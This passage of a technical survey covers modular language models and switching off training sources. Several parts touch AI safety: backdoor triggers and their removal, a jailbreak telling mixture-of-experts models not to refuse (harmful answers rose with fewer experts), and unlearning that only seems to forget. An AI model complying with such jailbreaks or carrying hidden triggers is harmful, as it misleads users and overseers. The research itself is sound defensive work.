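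The result concerns worst cases in parameter estimation, so the formula can't be used to calculate a value for a neural network. The same reasoning suggests that an operator who cannot tell which source is harmful should collect more labeled target examples before more source data. Chakraborty and Maity also show that the problem is easier if the operator knows which sources are closest to the target, if the sources form a few groups, or if the bad sources are very different from the target. Treating near copies as one group would also let leave-one-out find the harm from A and B in the earlier example.

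### Choosing sources for each input

All these searches choose one combination for a whole task, but a source may help with some inputs and harm others. A model that keeps its adapters separate can use a different combination for each input. Some methods choose that combination without training a router or using labeled examples of the target task. LoGo, for example, runs the input through the available adapters and ranks them by how strongly they respond or how confident the model's output is.

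D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAWeaver*, rank adapters by the direction of their response. A LoRA adapter $a$ changes a layer's output by a multiple of $B_a A_a h$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $A_a$ and $B_a$ are the adapter's two small matrices. The method first averages $h$ over sample texts from the adapter's training data, which gives $\mu_a$, and stores the direction of $B_a A_a \mu_a$ as the adapter's prototype. For a new input $q$ with average layer input $\bar h(q)$, the adapter's score is

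$$S_a(q) = \cos\big(B_a A_a \bar h(q),\; B_a A_a \mu_a\big).$$

The score is high when the adapter changes the new input in the same direction as it changes its own training texts. Each layer uses the highest-scoring adapters, weighted by a softmax, and switches off the rest for that input. Different layers can use different adapters. Each prototype depends only on its own source and the frozen model, so an operator can permanently remove a source by deleting its adapter and prototypes, without retraining.

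D Souza and colleagues tested this on two LLaMA-2 models with adapters for 48 language tasks. They ran each method with all the adapters available and again with the adapter for the input's task withheld. The table gives average scores and includes LoRARetriever, which trains a separate model to choose adapters.

| Method | 7B model, all adapters | 7B model, own adapter withheld | 13B model, all adapters | 13B model, own adapter withheld |
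|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the task's own adapter | 58.2 | – | 62.7 | – |
| LoRAWeaver | 50.2 | 47.7 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| LoGo, ranking by strength of response | 46.0 | 45.6 | 50.9 | 49.8 |
| LoGo, ranking by confidence | 44.1 | 43.7 | 50.9 | 49.6 |
| LoRARetriever | 52.1 | 46.0 | 54.6 | 47.0 |

LoRAWeaver scored higher than LoGo in every column, but 6 to 8 points lower than the adapter trained for the task. A fixed choice is therefore hard to beat on average when the operator knows which task an input belongs to. LoRAWeaver did better on some tasks, such as closed-book question answering, where it scored 48.0 with the smaller model and 62.5 with the larger one, compared with 44.5 and 56.5 for the adapters trained for those tasks.

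None of these scores measures harm directly. A high LoRAWeaver score means that an adapter changes an input in much the same way as it changes its own training data, but Siboni and Rostami found that a source can resemble the target and still lower accuracy on it. An operator could first use labeled examples to find and delete sources that harm the target task, then let a per-input method choose among the rest.

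## Does removal repair the harmed task as well as retraining or multi-task fine-tuning would?

An operator who has found a removal set can switch those sources off, retrain without them, or give up on separate components and use another kind of model. Choosing well takes five scores on the target task:

- All on: the modular model with every source switched on.
- Off: the same model with the removal set switched off and no other weight changed.
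- Retrained: a model of the same design, trained from the start without the removal set.
- Target alone: a model trained only on the target's data.
- Multi-task fine-tuning: an ordinary model without separate components, fine-tuned on the target and all the sources together.

The comparison is fair only if all five start from the same pretrained model and use the same target examples and similar amounts of compute. The test set must also exclude any examples the operator used to choose the removal set.

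The first three scores give the recovered share, the part of retraining's gain that the switch achieves:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{off} - \text{all on}}{\text{retrained} - \text{all on}}.$$

Suppose the model scores 70 with all sources on, 74 with the harmful ones off and 76 after retraining. The recovered share is 4/6, so switching them off achieved two thirds of the gain from retraining. Now suppose training on the target alone scores 73 and multi-task fine-tuning scores 77. Switching off the harmful sources still beats training on the target alone, but the operator would have done better with multi-task fine-tuning, which never separates the sources. The recovered share doesn't reflect this because it doesn't include the multi-task score.

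The share is also sensitive to noise. If each of the three scores could be off by one point, the true share could be anywhere from one third to one. If retraining gains only a point, even the sign of the share is uncertain. In a design that allows exact removal, switching a source off gives the same model as retraining without it. The share is then 1 whenever retraining changes the score at all, so the more useful comparison is with multi-task fine-tuning.

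Most studies report two or three of the five scores. For example, GRAM's comparison with data filtering includes the "off" and "retrained" scores, but none of its sources harmed the core.

### Tests that switch parts off in a finished model

The clearest case of a score rising when a component is switched off comes from robotics. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), researchers froze a pretrained network that controls a robot and trained an editor to correct its actions. An editor trained on two tasks raised success on those tasks from 18 to 87 percent. On 18 other tasks, the robot succeeded in 5.4 percent of attempts with the editor and 23.0 percent without it. The editor turned 4.1 percent of attempts from failure to success and 21.6 percent from success to failure.

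Switching the editor off repairs all of this damage, but only because it restores the original frozen network, as switching off every source did for the cabinet pictures. Operators usually want to remove one source and keep the others, and there is much less evidence that this works. In the robot study, training editors on 16 or 112 tasks instead of two also reduced the harm, so adding sources can sometimes be a better repair than removing one.

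Another option is to make a component harmless outside its own task. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) found that adding other tasks' vectors to a model fine-tuned for one task could lower its performance. To prevent this, the researchers trained each model a little more before merging, so that it gave the same predictions as the pretrained model on other tasks' inputs. This improved the merged models in all the main experiments, but it requires extra training and unlabeled inputs from each task.

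In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) took image classifiers trained on data that included wrong labels or hidden triggers and tried to match the score of a model retrained on clean data alone. They briefly fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption, then subtracted a multiple of the resulting task vector from the corrupted classifier. For triggers, they chose the smallest multiple on a fixed grid at which the trigger succeeded on at most 1 percent of these examples.

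The subtraction recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels and nearly eliminated the triggers. This is better evidence of repair than most tests of negation provide, because the model had trained on the harmful material. However, the edit changes weights throughout the model, and it removes a type of error rather than a dataset.

Switching off internal features can also fail where further training succeeds. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a language model had picked up an unwanted behavior from training examples that warned against it. Setting four features linked to the behavior to zero left its rate at 88 percent. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced the rate to 0. Other features probably carried the same association, so the behavior could persist without those four.

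### Bypassing a layer

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, looked for harmful parts in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models have no separate component for each source, so the team switched off layers. They set the weights of one layer's attention block to zero, which lets the signal pass around that block unchanged. The score for layer $\ell$ is

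$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{layer } \ell \text{ off}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{all layers on}).$$

The TaLo method computes this score for every layer on 10 to 20 labeled examples of the target task. It then switches off the layer with the largest gain for all later examples, or none if no layer stands out.

In LLaVA-Next, a model with 32 layers, 54 percent of the tasks in one benchmark improved by more than 5 percent when the team switched off whichever single layer helped each task most. That figure takes the best of 32 attempts per task, so some of the improvement is luck. The table gives the more useful results on fresh examples, as the average change over ten tasks in percentage points.

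| Examples used to choose the layer | LLaVA-Next (8B) | Qwen2-VL (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3.9 | +1.7 |
| 15 | +5.4 | +1.4 |
| 20 | +2.7 | −0.3 |

The largest gain was 16.6 points, for Qwen2-VL on questions about maps, using 15 examples. With 10 examples the gain was 2.4 points, and with 20 there was none. All the reported scores on this task are multiples of 1/42, which suggests that the test had 42 questions and that the gain was seven of them. More examples should lead to a better choice of layer, so the lack of such a trend also suggests noise. Liu and colleagues also chose tasks on which the models did poorly, and they say some tasks have no harmful layer.

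Liu and colleagues compared TaLo, which switches off a layer, with fine-tuning on the same few examples. On mathematics questions, LLaVA-Next averaged 30.5 percent unmodified, 32.2 with a LoRA adapter and 33.3 with TaLo. On questions that require reasoning about objects in a picture, the corresponding averages were 54.0, 55.6 and 58.3. Switching off a layer may therefore be competitive with fine-tuning when labeled examples are very scarce. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may do better with plenty of data.

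Every source changed every layer during training, though, so switching off a layer removes a little of what each source taught. A gain shows that the layer's computation hurts the target task, but not which data caused the problem. The operator also couldn't get the same model by leaving out a dataset and retraining, so the recovered share has no meaning here. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that each layer learns a compromise that works well for most tasks and badly for some.

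### Earlier tests with adapters and experts

Researchers first switched off parts of models mainly to save computation or to learn what a task depends on. In *AdapterDrop*, Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) removed the least active adapters from each layer of AdapterFusion models that combined eight adapters. With two adapters left, the models did about as well as with all eight, and inference was 68 percent faster.

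Most of the adapters therefore neither helped nor harmed once the fusion layer had learned its weights. Removing a harmful adapter gains nothing if the fusion layer already gives it almost no weight. Pruning would keep a harmful adapter with a large weight, because the method ranks adapters by activity.

Ye, Zha and Ren (2022), in *Eliciting and Understanding Cross-Task Skills with Task-Level Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a model on 120 language tasks. Each of its 12 layers had three experts, and a router selected among them by task. The researchers then disabled experts that the router tended to use for a given type of task, so that the router used its next-ranked expert instead. On an emotion-recognition test, the score fell from 82.1 to 65.5 with one expert disabled and to 16.2 with three. Writing email subject lines was the only one of the nine tasks in this experiment that improved, from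 14.5 to 15.3 with one expert disabled. Such a small rise in one of nine tasks is weak evidence of repair. The tasks shared experts, so disabling one did not remove a training source.

Later tests on mixture-of-experts models found that many experts are not specific to one kind of text. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) found a clearly separate group of experts for only one of six kinds of material, Arabic text. Spanish failed the test on a new collection of text because it shared experts with Arabic. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) found that removing one expert the router had selected for a concept did not reliably hurt that concept more than removing a comparable expert.

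### Training the sources apart or together

Even a perfect switch may not be worth using if separate training makes the whole model worse. Ali, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *MoTE* on five tasks that use instructional videos. They replaced each feedforward layer of a language model with one expert per task and one shared expert. Each input uses the shared expert and the expert for its own task.

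In one version, they trained everything together. In the other, they trained the model on recognizing the current step, froze it, and then added experts for the remaining tasks one at a time, training only the new expert.

| Task | Trained together (%) | Added one at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the current step | 65.1 | 63.1 |
| Predict the next step | 50.3 | 46.2 |
| Recognize the overall activity | 94.4 | 92.8 |
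| Predict the remaining steps | 50.5 | 48.4 |
| Predict them when told the activity | 54.2 | 54.6 |
| Average | 62.9 | 61.0 |

Joint training did better on four of the five tasks, so on balance these sources helped each other. The gap also depends on what the frozen parts learned first. When Ali and colleagues started with a model trained to narrate a different collection of videos and trained only the five new experts, the average was 62.7, nearly matching joint training.

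An ordinary model with the same starting point but no task experts averaged 59.3, lower than either modular version. It also used fewer parameters per input, 1.2 billion compared with 2.0 billion for the modular models. When the team ran all five experts on every input, which used the full stored capacity but ended the separation between tasks, the average was 61.5. Extra capacity therefore probably explains much of the modular models' advantage over the ordinary model.

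Ali and colleagues also removed the added experts one by one, and the scores on the remaining tasks did not change. Removal is therefore useful for withdrawing a capability, but it cannot repair a harmed task, because no task uses another task's expert. Any harm from other sources must be in the shared parts, which the switch does not change, so the recovered share for a harmed task in this design is zero.

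An older study favored separate training more strongly. *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared T0, a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a large collection of tasks, with 296 adapters that each learned one task on a frozen model of the same size. On 36 datasets that both T0 and the adapters had trained on, choosing an adapter by text similarity gave an average score of 57.7, compared with 47.3 for T0. The adapters' advantage was largest in sorting texts by topic (96.5 to 60.0), while T0 was better at recognizing paraphrases (76.6 to 73.0).

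In the study's best-known result, a single adapter trained on commonsense questions about short texts scored 54.6 on 11 datasets that neither it nor T0 had seen, compared with 51.4 for T0. The adapter was chosen as the best of 296 on those same datasets, which inflates the gap. Its lead on 13 other tests was smaller, at 48.1 to 46.8. The best adapter for writing tasks, trained to summarize dialogues, scored about 9 points below T0 on the 11 datasets. Choosing an adapter by similarity also did worse than T0 on new writing tasks, scoring 32.6 against 38.0.

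Jang and colleagues warned that larger models might suffer less from negative transfer. Later results are mixed. FlexOlmo did worse than a jointly trained mixture that used twice the compute, but slightly better than one that used the same compute. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), separate training protected safety behavior that otherwise deteriorated during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. However, the researchers had to let some shared layers adapt to get good results, so removal is no longer exact.

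### Leaving the source on and training a new encoder beside it

An operator can also leave the harmful source in place and give the target task a second set of features. Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025) call this method REFINE in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*. It keeps the pretrained representation $f(x)$ frozen, trains a small new encoder $h(x)$ on the target data, and trains a readout that uses both. If the frozen features are misleading, the readout can use the new encoder's features instead.

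Their theory covers a simple version of the model,

$$g(x) = u\,h(x) + v^\top f(x),$$

where training sets the number $u$, the vector $v$ and the weights of $h$. They prove that its error, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, is at most of the order of

$$r^{\frac{2d}{2\beta+d}}\, n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} + \frac{p}{n},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of target examples, $d$ the number of input variables, $p$ the number of frozen features and $\beta$ the smoothness of the function to learn. The number $r$ measures how much of that function the frozen features leave unexplained.

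With $d = 3$ and $\beta = 1.5$, the formula becomes $r/\sqrt{n} + p/n$. For 10,000 examples and 50 frozen features, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.005 if the features are useless and $r = 1$. Training from scratch has an error on the order of 0.01, so the useless features add error, but this added error shrinks faster than the main term as data grows. If the features capture most of the function and $r = 0.1$, the total is 0.006.

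The theory guarantees that, as the target data grows, REFINE's worst-case error shrinks at least as fast as that of training from scratch or of fitting a readout to the frozen features, whichever is better. This assumes a smooth target function, Gaussian noise, squared error, an encoder of suitable size, training that finds the best fit, and a fixed $p$. With 500 frozen features in the example above, the second term alone is 0.05, so the theory does not rule out harm on a small dataset.

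The experiments show both the benefit and this limit. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the first three rows, the source and target are different datasets. In the last two, both are CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but the source has random wrong labels.

| Source and target | Target alone | Readout on frozen features | LoRA | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 56.6 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 54.4 |
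| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 (photographs) | 48.7 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.4 |
| Book reviews to kitchen reviews | 71.7 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| 40% of source labels wrong | 56.1 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| 80% of source labels wrong | 56.6 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 56.6 |

REFINE had the highest accuracy in six of seven transfers between different datasets. In the other, shown in the first row, training on the target alone was 2.2 points better. With 80 percent of the source labels wrong, REFINE avoided a collapse but did no better than ignoring the source. With 40 percent wrong, it beat a plain readout by less than a point. Its main advantage is that the operator does not need to know in advance whether the source helps.

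REFINE can also add information that the source never had. Xu and colleagues used it to classify cells in a human lymph node with a pretrained model whose features captured gene activity but not cell location. With 1,000 labeled cells, a readout or adapter on the frozen features scored 0.24 to 0.29, a new model that used location scored 0.47, and REFINE scored about 0.52. No switch could have produced this gain, because the frozen features lacked location.

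### A source's value depends on the training method

All these comparisons assume that a harmful source is harmful however the model trains. Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this in *Watch and Learn*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on five synthetic sources, each of which requires the model to work out a hidden rule from example images and their answers. They then retrained it, leaving out each source in turn, under each of three training methods. One was ordinary fine-tuning. The other two hid about half of the example answers, by blocking the model's attention to them or replacing them with placeholders.

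The table gives the change in average accuracy, in points, when they left out each source.

| Source left out | Ordinary fine-tuning | Answers blocked | Answers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon sides | −2.6 | −3.0 | −9.7 |
| Shape concepts (Bongard-LOGO) | +2.6 | −3.9 | −6.5 |
| Grid transformations | −2.4 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Triangle arithmetic | −10.2 | −8.3 | −7.4 |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | −1.0 | −16.7 | −6.7 |

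With ordinary fine-tuning, an operator would want to remove the shape concepts because doing so raises accuracy by 2.6 points, but the same removal lowers accuracy with either of the other methods. Leaving out CLEVR lowers accuracy by 1.0 point or 16.7 points, depending on the method. The 2.6-point gain could be noise, but the difference of almost 16 points is less likely to be.

Each change in the table is the retrained model's score minus the score with all sources on. This difference is the denominator of the recovered share, so an operator can't take it from someone else's training run and combine it with scores from their own modular model. Leaving out a source also removed 15 to 21 percent of the training examples, whereas Siboni and Rostami's transfer map kept the total fixed. Some of the losses may therefore come from having less data, but that can't explain why the same omission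 had such different effects under different methods.

### What each option costs, and when it wins

| Option | Training | Scores needed to choose sources | Storage | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch components off | One run per source, or one joint run | One per combination, without training | Shared network and all components | Slower if several components run |
| Retrain without the sources | One full run per combination tried | One per run | One model per removal set | Ordinary |
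| Target alone | One run per target | None | One model per target | Ordinary |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | One run on everything | None | One model | Ordinary |
| REFINE | One small run per target | None | Frozen model and a small encoder per target | Both encoders run |

Components are often quick to train but make the model slower to run and larger to store. Rücklé and colleagues found that training steps with adapters were up to 60 percent faster than full fine-tuning, but inference was 4 to 6 percent slower with a single adapter and 62 percent slower with eight fused adapters. Jang and colleagues' adapters had 100 million parameters each, so all 296 together have about 30 billion, ten times as many as the model they were attached to. MoTE stores 5.3 billion parameters and takes 1.8 seconds to answer a test request, compared with 1.2 billion parameters and 1.3 seconds for the ordinary model.

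Modular training saves the most work when sources arrive over time. Suppose ten sources of equal size arrive one after another. Training a component for each takes ten units of work, while retraining on everything after each arrival takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units. Modular training also saves work when many targets each need a different set of sources removed.

For a single target task and a source already known to be harmful, retraining once without the source is usually better if the operator can afford it and still has the data. Retraining also removes harm that has spread into the shared weights, which switching off a component leaves unchanged. Switching off is preferable when retraining is too expensive or must wait, but only if the model was trained with the component both on and off, or its design allows exact removal. Otherwise, the gain may be canceled by co-adaptation, in which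 the rest of the model has come to depend on the component.

Multi-task fine-tuning makes sense when most sources help the target and nobody will need to withdraw one later. Training on the target alone is best when the target has enough data and the sources together harm it. It is also an easy check on any removal set. REFINE suits an operator who has a finished model without switches and enough labeled target examples to train a small encoder. It does not remove the source, so it doesn't help someone who must withdraw the data.

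## What can an operator control this way, and how does it fail?

Besides repairing a harmed task, an operator can use the switches to give different users different sources, withdraw one contributor's data, or trace an output to a source.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask a model what an average cardiac visit costs. Only the cardiologist's answer can draw on patient records. In tests, the researchers trained one LoRA adapter for each of 21 websites, and a retriever picked the best-fitting adapter for each query from those the user was allowed to use. With the language model Mistral-7B, perplexity on a website's pages was 1.9 when that site's adapter was available and 28.2 when it was not. GRAM's capability profiles offer similar control.

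An operator can withdraw a whole source by deleting its component, as in FlexOlmo's opt-out. If only some documents need to be withdrawn, the operator retrains the one adapter that learned from them. Fleshman and colleagues estimate that this takes up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on the whole collection again. The operator also needs to refit the retriever, because it learned to distinguish the websites using samples from all of them.

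If a new component makes a task worse, the operator can switch it off, investigate, and switch it back on later. Running the component at partial strength may also work. When Roland and colleagues scaled a GRAM module's output from zero to full strength, the module's capability returned and core performance did not change. They did not test this on a task that a module had made worse.

To trace an output, the operator switches off each active component in turn and generates the output again. If the output changes, the component contributed to it, and in designs with exact removal this gives exact attribution. A component may still have contributed even if the output stays the same, because a near copy may have compensated for its removal.

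### Routing by access policy

Different users can safely have different sources only if the excluded ones have no influence on the answer. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, turned this into a formal requirement called non-interference. The training data $D$ consists of domains $d_1, \ldots, d_m$, such as a company's code repositories, and a policy $a$ lists those that a user may access. Let $M_D(a,x)$ be the model's output probabilities for input $x$. If two datasets $D$ and $D'$ contain the same data in every domain on the list, then

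$$M_D(a,x) = M_{D'}(a,x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Changes to the forbidden domains must not affect the user's output. This requirement is close to the definition of exact removal, with the policy deciding which sources to remove.

A router trained on all the data breaks this rule, just as it breaks the conditions for exact removal. Tiwari and colleagues therefore trained one adapter per domain and used fixed rules to choose among them:

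1. An existing encoder turns part of the user's text into a vector.
2. The router compares this vector with one for each permitted domain. It adds a bonus of up to 0.4 for the domain's share of the permitted training data, since adapters with more data tend to predict better.
3. The model runs the three highest-scoring adapters and averages their predictions with the same kind of weights as DEMix, but favors no domain in advance.

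A faster version first sorts similar domains into clusters. It computes each cluster's center from permitted domains only, but it forms the clusters from all domains, so a forbidden domain can affect which permitted ones are grouped together. By the strict definition this is a leak, although Tiwari and colleagues present this version as secure too.

One experiment used GPT-2 with 50 Reddit communities as domains and sampled 500 of the $2^{50}$ possible policies. Access to one domain lowered perplexity by 11.5 percent relative to the pretrained model, and access to all 50 lowered it by 38 percent. A single model fine-tuned on all the data without separation improved it by 48 percent. Running three adapters in parallel added at most 1.9 percent to the response time but required three times the computing resources.

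When a policy excluded the community that the test text came from but allowed many others, the largest improvement was only slightly smaller, because the other adapters almost made up for the missing one. An access policy therefore controls which data the model uses, but the user may still get the same capability from other sources.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) ties adapters to secret keys in the prompt. This controls which adapter is used but not what that adapter has learned, and anyone who steals a key has the same access as an authorized user until the operator changes the key.

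### Public and private abilities in one set of weights

These designs assume that the operator runs the model. Anyone who downloads all the weights can switch on every component, so a developer who publishes a model must withhold the private components. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, instead publish one set of weights that works in two arrangements. A secret key lists pairs of attention heads and pairs of neurons to swap between layers. The model shows its private abilities only after these swaps.

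Swapping parts of a finished model would wreck it, so both arrangements have to train from the start. They first learn from public text. The swappable weights, about 5 percent of the total, learn only through the keyed arrangement, which pushes the public one to rely on the rest. The developer then freezes the other weights and trains the swappable ones on private data, again through the keyed arrangement. The loss in this stage is

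$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{after}}\big),$$

where the second term measures how far the public arrangement's predictions on public text have drifted, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drift.

A 650-million-parameter model learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, and its public arrangement got no better at Spanish. A smaller model memorized 400 invented biographies the same way, and its public arrangement could recall none of them. Training the keyed arrangement on every twentieth step adds about 5 percent to the compute needed for pretraining. In a separate comparison, a model trained this way needed about 6 percent more steps than an ordinary one to do equally well on public text.

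El Feghali and colleagues also tried to extract the biographies without the full key. Fine-tuning the public arrangement on half of the biographies revealed nothing about the other half. Applying part of the key revealed almost nothing until that part included more than 90 percent of the swaps. The fine-tuning attack was fairly easy to resist because the biographies were invented, so learning one gives no clue to another, whereas learning part of a real subject helps with the rest. The researchers tested only three attacks, on small models, and offer no proof of security.

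This design also gives less control than separate components. With several keys, each tier includes all the lower ones, so three keys give four configurations, while three independent switches give eight. Training on the private data changes weights that the public arrangement uses, so going back to that arrangement does not exactly remove the data's influence. As with FlexOlmo, the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

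### Adapters that absorb an unwanted trait

Sometimes the same data teaches both a useful trait and a harmful one, so removing the source would lose both. To keep only the useful one, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, first train a LoRA adapter on other data that shows only the harmful trait. They then freeze this adapter and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the model already shows the harmful trait, training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. They discard the first adapter before deployment and keep the second.

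This method relies on co-adaptation between the adapters, which usually interferes with removal. Because the first adapter learns the unwanted trait, the second does not, so the trait disappears when the first adapter is removed.

In one of nine tests, the training data contained harmful advice about extreme sports, written in French. Training on such data can make a model harmful on other subjects too. The team wanted the model to learn to answer in French without this side effect, so they trained the inoculation adapter on harmful answers to unrelated questions. The final model was less harmful than one trained with inoculation prompting, an earlier method that adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts. It used French about as often.

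The method also partly suppresses wanted traits. On average across the nine tests, the plain version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than prompting did. Two versions with trainable gates, which control how strongly the adapter acts, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one. Results varied widely between tests, so the size of any advantage over older methods is uncertain.

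A random control adapter of the same size had almost no effect. A control adapter for an unrelated trait weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait, but suppressed the unwanted one much less than the correct adapter did. The second adapter may therefore learn some things in a way that depends on whatever is attached during training, which would explain why wanted traits suffer too.

Removal can also leave backdoors, which are prompts that bring out the unwanted trait without asking for it. After inoculation prompting, even telling a model that it was not evil could bring out the trait. The plain adapter added no backdoors in the three tests for them, but the gated versions added some. An automated search of models trained with the plain adapter and with one gated version found no backdoors beyond those in the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence and warn that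 triggers related to the subject of the training data may persist.

### How a removal can fail

The shared layers train on every source, so they keep some of what they learned from a source after the operator switches it off. To detect this, the operator can switch off every component and test the shared layers on the source's material. If they do better than shared layers that never trained on that source, they still hold some of its knowledge. A recovery test can also find knowledge that is suppressed but not erased.

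In a mixture-of-experts model, knowledge can also survive in experts that the router has stopped using. *SEUF* (2024) found that gradient-based unlearning tends to shift the router to other experts, so the model appears to forget. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by forcing inputs back through the original experts. This attack recovered 11 percent of the knowledge after standard unlearning and 3 percent after GRIP's own method, which limits how the router can change.

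Switching off one source may do little if a similar source still has the same effect, as happened with the twinned characters. An operator can detect this by switching off the whole group and checking whether the effect is much larger than the sum of the effects of switching off each source alone.

Training text with the wrong source label trains the wrong component, so its influence remains when the operator switches off the correct one. To find such text, the operator can keep the correct component off and switch off each of the others in turn. If switching off a supposedly unrelated component removes the source's knowledge, that component's training data may contain mislabelled text or a legitimate source on the same subject, and checking the data will show which. A developer can also plant invented facts under the wrong label before training and count how many the model still knows with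 the correct component off.

**A router can send inputs to poor substitutes.** When the right component is missing, the next choice may be worse than none. Gemma-7B's perplexity on a website's pages rose from 3.1 to 68.0 when Fleshman and colleagues withheld that website's adapter and the router used another. Their comparison does not include the model with no adapter, so we can't tell how much of the increase, if any, came from the substitute. Even with all the adapters available, using the two best matches instead of one raised Gemma's perplexity to 588.

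The test is to score the affected inputs with the substitute and again with no component at all. The operator should also check whether other inputs have changed routes. Zhu and colleagues measure this with

$$\text{routing stability} = \frac{|S_{\text{before}} \cap S_{\text{after}}|}{|S_{\text{before}} \cup S_{\text{after}}|},$$

averaged over inputs the model should still handle well, where $S$ is the set of experts that an input uses in a layer. An input that used experts 1 and 2 before and uses 2 and 3 afterwards scores 1/3. Standard unlearning lowered the average to as little as 0.21. Deleting an expert always changes some routes, so a low score is a reason to check the outputs but does not prove harm.

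*EMO* (2026) tries to prevent poor substitutes during pretraining. Its router chooses a pool of experts for each document and keeps every token within that pool, so groups of experts learn to work without the others.

A model may refuse fewer harmful requests after a removal even if its accuracy hardly changes. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine mixture-of-experts models with about two thirds of their usual experts per token, a common way to save time. The models received 472 harmful requests with a jailbreak that told them not to refuse. Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful answers to 46.6 percent of the requests with all its usual experts and 65.0 percent with fewer, while its MMLU score fell by less than two points. Two other models became significantly less safe, while some became safer. Without the jailbreak, Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change, so a test with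 plain requests would have missed the problem.

Whether a model becomes less safe depends partly on whether it rescales the remaining experts' weights. All five models that don't rescale them became less safe at some level of reduction. Of the four that do, only one became significantly less safe, and only when it used two of its eight experts and its accuracy had collapsed.

These experiments dropped the lowest-ranked experts for each token, not everything from one source. They show that refusals can depend on experts that contribute little to accuracy, but they don't show how often switching off a source would weaken refusals. Using all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer almost eliminated the problem. An operator who must withdraw data can't use that remedy, because the component trained on that data has to stay off throughout.

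An operator can test a component's effect by sending the same requests with it on and off and counting how many answers change from safe to harmful and how many change the other way. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 answers changed from safe to harmful and 14 changed from harmful to safe. Two runs of the unmodified model differed by 9 changes in one direction and 11 in the other from noise alone.

**Harm to another target task.** Even a removal that works as intended can harm a task that was left out of the search. For example, an operator might want to improve report summaries in a model that also answers customer questions.

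| Sources switched off | Report summaries (%) | Customer questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 80 |
| Forum posts | 76 | 71 |
| News | 73 | 80 |
| Forum posts and news | 77 | 70 |

A search that scores configurations only on summaries would switch off both sources and lower the score on customer questions by ten points. If the model has to use one configuration for everything, switching off only news is better, because it improves summaries without harming customer questions. If each task can have its own switches, the operator can get 77 on summaries and keep 80 on customer questions, but has to test and maintain two configurations.

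### Checks before deployment

An operator who has chosen a removal set can check it in five steps:

1. Compare it with the full model on fresh test data that played no part in the search.
2. Switch off randomly chosen components of similar size that the target task uses about as much. If the task improves equally, the gain is not specific to the chosen sources.
3. Switch off groups of similar sources, to find any that cover for each other.
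4. Run a recovery test if the aim is to withdraw data or a capability. A repair doesn't need one.
5. Run a regression suite on every retained task, including refusals with and without jailbreaks. Set the largest acceptable drop for each task beforehand, and rerun the full model to measure the noise.

A large test suite will produce false alarms. With 40 tasks and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, an average of two tasks will appear to get worse by chance. The operator should therefore repeat any failed test on new examples.

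### Is every configuration a new model?

A reasonable objection to such switches is that each configuration is a new model and needs its own evaluation. The refusal results support this, since a small change in the number of active experts made some models much less safe without an obvious loss of accuracy. Running the whole regression suite on every configuration is even less practical than scoring each one on a single target task. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that separate adapters for each user role become hard to maintain as roles multiply, and that they split up representations the roles could share.

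A retrained or fine-tuned model needs the same evaluation as a new configuration, plus the training itself. An operator only has to test the configurations people will use, and can block the rest. A repair usually needs one new configuration, and the operator can return to the old one if something goes wrong. Some tests are quick. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that a refusal test with 1,416 requests takes minutes on one GPU.

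After deleting an expert, the operator can sometimes reuse old test results. In a design like FlexOlmo, the deletion cannot change the output for an input that never used that expert in any layer, so the operator only has to rerun the other test inputs. This avoids few reruns when each token uses half the experts, as in FlexOlmo itself.

Switches are harder to justify when every user has a different access policy. An operator could test a random sample of policies, but even if 500 all passed, up to about 0.6 percent of the others could still fail. Non-interference guarantees that forbidden data has no influence on an answer, but not that the answer is accurate or safe. Switches are therefore more useful for reliability when the operator can limit the model to a short list of tested configurations.
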